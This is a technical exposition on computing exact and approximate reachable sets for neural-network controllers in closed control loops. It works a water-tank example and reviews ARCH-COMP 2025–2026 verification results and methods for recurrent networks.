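Computing the whole output set is often unnecessary when checking one network against one unsafe region. A search-based solver such as Reluplex can stop at the first violating input, and it can prove safety without computing the whole set. On property 1 of the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal was far faster than the face-lattice program, which builds the exact output set.

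The whole output set is worth computing when a later calculation depends on it. The main case is a network that controls a physical system. The network's outputs change the system's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input, so a verifier uses the output set at one step to find the input set for the next.

### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe it by a state vector x, which might hold positions and speeds. In the simplest model, time advances in steps:

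x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), u(k) = g(x(k)).

Here u is the control signal, g is the network, A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes the effect of the control. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, apply the exact method for ReLU networks to this loop. (In their model, A and B can also switch between several versions over time.) Starting from a set X₀ of possible initial states, the algorithm repeats these steps:

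1. Compute the network's output set G_k for the inputs in X_k.
2. Combine X_k and G_k, using the equation for the plant, to get the next set of states X_{k+1}.
3. Check X_{k+1} against the unsafe region.

A search-based solver could in principle handle this problem too. With a linear plant, each step is a ReLU network, so ten steps form one large network with ten copies of the controller, and the solver could look for an initial state that leads to the unsafe region. But this "unrolled" network grows with every step, and Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that unrolling scales poorly for this reason. Many plants also follow nonlinear equations, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly.

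### Two steps of a small example

Suppose x is the water level in a tank, in metres above a target. The controller can open a drain but can't add water:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), u(k) = −½ ReLU(x(k)).

The level starts between −1 and 1, and it must never fall to −1.25 or below.

If the level is above the target, half of the excess drains at each step. Otherwise the level stays the same. The level is therefore between −1 and 0.5 after one step and between −1 and 0.25 after two, so the tank is safe.

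A program that keeps only a range for the state and a range for the control gets a different answer. Adding the control's range, −0.5 to 0, to the state's range gives −1.5 to 1 after one step, which already overlaps the unsafe region. The value −1.5 combines a level of −1 with a drain of 0.5, but the controller drains that much only when the level is 1. The second step starts from this inflated range and gives −2 to 1.

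| Step | True range of the level | State and control treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 0.25 | −2 to 1 |
| 10 | −1 to 0.001 | −6 to 1 |

The true range shrinks while the computed range grows by 0.5 at every step, because the program carries the false states from each step into the next. If the plant amplified its state, it would also amplify the earlier errors, which could then grow exponentially.

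The true ranges also let us prove safety for all later steps, which the inflated ranges never do. Every state that is possible after one step was already possible at the start, so no later step can lead outside the initial range.

Xiang and colleagues state that their algorithm computes the exact set of states. This is correct if the program pairs each state with its own control, which is one way to read their formula. But the part of the algorithm that handles the network returns only the set of controls G_k, without recording which state produced each one. A program that combined every state in X_k with every control in G_k would compute an over-approximation. Its SAFE verdicts would still be valid, but an overlap with the unsafe region would not prove that the system is unsafe.

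### Keeping the state and the control together

Star sets can preserve the link because the state and the control can share the same weights. If a star describes the states as x = c + Vα, the exact method describes the controls in each piece as u = c′ + V′α, with the same α and the constraints for that piece. The next state is then

Ax + Bu = (Ac + Bc′) + (AV + BV′)α.

For the tank with the drain open, x = α and u = −α/2, with α between 0 and 1. Their sum, α/2, ranges from 0 to 0.5. Adding the ranges of x and u separately would give −0.5 to 1.

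Approximate stars also preserve the link between state and control. In the first step, the triangle relaxation adds a weight h for the neuron's output, with h ≥ 0, h ≥ α and h ≤ (α + 1)/2. The next level is α − h/2, which linear programming bounds between −1 and 0.5. In the second step, the range is −1 to 0.25. Both ranges are exact, so the false alarm in this example comes from losing the link between state and control, not from relaxing the ReLU.

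A nonlinear plant bends the set of states, and shapes with flat sides fit a bent set poorly. Polynomial zonotopes fit better because they allow powers and products of the weights. For example, the points (α, α²), with α between −1 and 1, form an arc of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope can only enclose this arc in a larger region. Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that covers the remaining error, serve the same purpose as polynomial zonotopes.

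Hybrid zonotopes preserve the link through shared equations. Zhang and Xu define a "constrained product" of two sets, which keeps only the pairs of points that come from the same initial state. For the tank, the pairs of state and control lie on a bent line. Treating state and control as independent would replace this line with a rectangle 2 wide and 0.5 high.

### The example from 2018

Exact sets become hard to compute over many steps. If the controller splits each polytope into N pieces, there can be Nᵏ of them after k steps. Xiang and colleagues therefore replace the union at each step with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. This leaves one polytope per step but fills in any gaps, so the result is an over-approximation.

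In one numerical example, the plant has two state variables and alternates between two randomly generated pairs of matrices. The controller has four hidden neurons and two outputs. Both state variables start between −1 and 1, and the unsafe region is the square where both lie between 3 and 5. The method proved safety for the first 5 steps but was inconclusive for 10. None of the 400 simulated runs entered the unsafe region.

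The network in this example is probably easier to analyze than it looks. With the printed weights, the contributions of the first two hidden neurons cancel to within rounding, and the other two neurons are on for every state in the initial square. If the output layer has no ReLU, as is usual, the controller is therefore linear for those states. Multiplying out the matrices shows that, as long as those two neurons stay on, states in one direction grow by about 52% every two steps. Much of the growth in the computed sets probably comes from this real instability rather than from error.

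Treating the state and the control as independent would still add a noticeable error. If the first step uses the first pair of matrices, the computed ranges of the two state variables after that step would be 10% and 29% wider than the true ones.

### Plants in continuous time

Most plants move continuously, but a digital controller acts at intervals. In Xiang and Johnson's model, the network receives the state at fixed sampling times, and its output stays constant until the next one. The verifier alternates between computing the network's output set and using a differential equation to compute the set of states the plant can reach under those outputs. If safety has to hold at every moment, the second computation must also cover the states between sampling times.

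### Results from the ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" for verification tools, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools that took part in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. All except NNV returned in 2026 to attempt the same 12 benchmarks on the same hardware, according to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

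CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds for the network, and JuliaReach combines them with zonotopes. The following table gives their 2026 results on some of the benchmarks, with times in seconds:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | holds (3.2) | holds (2.9) | holds (0.5) |
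| Quadrotor reaches a target height and stays near it | holds (33) | holds (3,466) | unknown (9.5) |
| Double pendulum stays within limits, first controller | unknown (5.6) | holds (67) | holds (825) |
| Double pendulum stays within limits, second controller | violated (5.6) | violated (1.2) | violated (0.4) |
| Airplane stays within limits | violated (6.8) | violated (6.1) | violated (1.9) |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | holds (412) | holds (135) | not proved |
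| Robot avoids an obstacle, set-based training | holds (2.3) | holds (22) | holds (7.6) |
| Spacecraft respects a speed limit while docking | unknown (95) | no result | unknown (7.5) |

Ten of the 12 benchmarks were decided by at least one tool. No tool decided the docking task, and CORA solved CartPole only for a smaller set of initial states.

Computing the full set of states is worthwhile only when the system is safe or its safety is unknown. The tools found the violations without it. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets, because ordinary simulation of a differential equation has numerical errors. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every state variable and found violations within 18 control periods for the double pendulum and 7 for the airplane.

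CartPole shows how difficult long runs are. The controller must balance a pole on a moving cart, acting every 0.02 seconds. The specification covers the period from 8 to 10 seconds, so a proof must follow the loop for 500 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent steps make the computed sets too large. CORA succeeded after reducing the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the initial volume.

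On the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. But JuliaReach proved the same specification with half the range of initial speeds, so the size of the initial set matters too. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach proved the specification only with ranges 100 times narrower for each of the six quantities that vary at the start.

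Splitting the initial set also reduces the error, as it does for a single network. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 boxes, which partly explains its long running time.

The robot task shows that the way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with an algorithm that updated the weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. The two networks are the same size, but CORA verified the second about 180 times faster.

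The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, while the benchmarks hold the control constant between sampling times. This changes the verdict for a single pendulum. The other three tools proved that the pendulum enters its safe range in time, but immrax found a run in which it doesn't. (For a benchmark about controlling the rotation of a rigid body, the report's table lists a violation for immrax, but its text describes a successful proof.) A proof about the loop therefore depends on how the model represents timing, even when the network and the plant stay the same.

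One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons, issue a new advisory every second. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below an aircraft that is descending towards it. The vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The benchmark lets the pilot respond to most advisories with one of several accelerations, but the tools considered only one acceleration at each step. CORA and CROWN-Reach tried two rules for choosing it:

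| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot takes the middle acceleration | Pilot takes the acceleration closest to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

We can learn little about the networks from the violations in the last two rows, because no advisory could have prevented them. Under the benchmark's equations, an aircraft that starts at the nearest position, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is 99.5 feet from the intruder after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately pulls up as hard as the model allows.

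The verdicts barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but some running times changed more. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum took 2,399 seconds in the tables of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and 825 seconds a year later, after JuliaReach's developers rewrote the software for Taylor models. The controllers are small. Sasaki and colleagues report at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, and note that tools can analyse larger networks in isolation.

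### Exact sets forward and backward

A forward reachable set contains the states a system can reach from given initial states, while a backward reachable set contains the initial states from which the system reaches a given target. If the target is the unsafe region, the backward set contains exactly the starting points to avoid.

Zhang and Xu compute both the forward and backward reachable sets from the state-pair set, which contains every pair of an initial state and the state it reaches after a given number of steps. To get the forward set, a program keeps the pairs whose first state is among the initial states of interest and takes their second states. To get the backward set, it keeps the pairs whose second state is in the target and takes their first states.

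For the tank, the state-pair set after two steps contains the pairs (x, x) for levels from −1 to 0 and (x, x/4) for levels from 0 to 1. To find which initial levels leave the water at least 0.2 metres above the target after two steps, we restrict the second entry to 0.2 or more, which leaves the initial levels from 0.8 to 1. Restricting the second entry to −1.25 or less leaves no pairs, which proves again that the tank is safe at that step.

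Earlier work had represented the input-output relationship of feedforward networks as hybrid zonotopes. Zhang and Xu extend the approach to recurrent networks, which keep some hidden values from one step to the next:

h_t = ReLU(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + v).

The next state now depends on the network's stored values as well as the current state, so the method must also preserve the link between them. At each layer, the constrained product combines the values stored from the previous step with those from the layer below, keeping only combinations that come from the same initial state. This gives exact sets for ReLU networks without unrolling them. Zhang and Xu believe their method is the first to compute both kinds of set for recurrent networks in a control loop.

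The hybrid zonotope grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, with a neuron counted once for each step in which it is unstable. Each occurrence adds one binary weight, four continuous weights and three equations, whereas a list of pieces could double in length. Checking the hybrid zonotope against an unsafe region can still take exponential time.

To limit this growth, the user can choose how many unstable neurons the program treats exactly. The program picks those with the largest triangle relaxations and relaxes the rest. The triangle's area is −lu/2 for a neuron whose input ranges from l to u. In the tank, the neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1 in the first step and from −1 to 0.5 in the second, so the areas are 0.5 and 0.25. With a limit of one two-valued weight, the program would treat the neuron exactly in the first step and relax it in the second. Raising the limit never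 enlarges the computed set, and the set is exact once the limit covers every unstable neuron.

Zhang and Xu illustrate this on a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons, trained to imitate a simple moving object together with its controller. The method assumes that a recurrent network describes both the plant and the controller, so its proofs are about the learned model. They apply to the physical plant only if someone can bound the difference between the model and the plant.

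### Several properties, plots and dangerous inputs

Even without a control loop, one output set can be used to check several properties over the same inputs, as it was for properties 1 and 2 of the ACAS Xu networks. This is especially useful when the specification isn't final. In the example network from the first section, the exact output set shows that the maximum of y1 is 2. If the unsafe region is y1 ≥ c, the network is therefore unsafe for any c up to 2 and safe for any larger c. A solver that returns only verdicts would have to run again for each new value of c.

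A plot of the output set can reveal features that nobody thought to specify, such as the spike in the example network's set. With more than two or three outputs, a plot shows only a projection, in which separate sets can appear to overlap. For example, the point (0.5, 0.5, 2) lies outside the box in which all three coordinates are between 0 and 1, but it appears inside the box when only the first two coordinates are plotted. An overlap between the output set and the unsafe region in the plot therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe, but if they don't overlap in the plot, the full sets can't overlap either.

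For a single network, computing backward from the unsafe region shows how much of the input set is dangerous. In the example network, the inputs that lead to region A form a triangle. An engineer can use the set of dangerous inputs to look for a common cause, choose examples for retraining, or have a backup system take over whenever an input falls inside it. A single counterexample is much less useful because it doesn't show where the dangerous inputs end.
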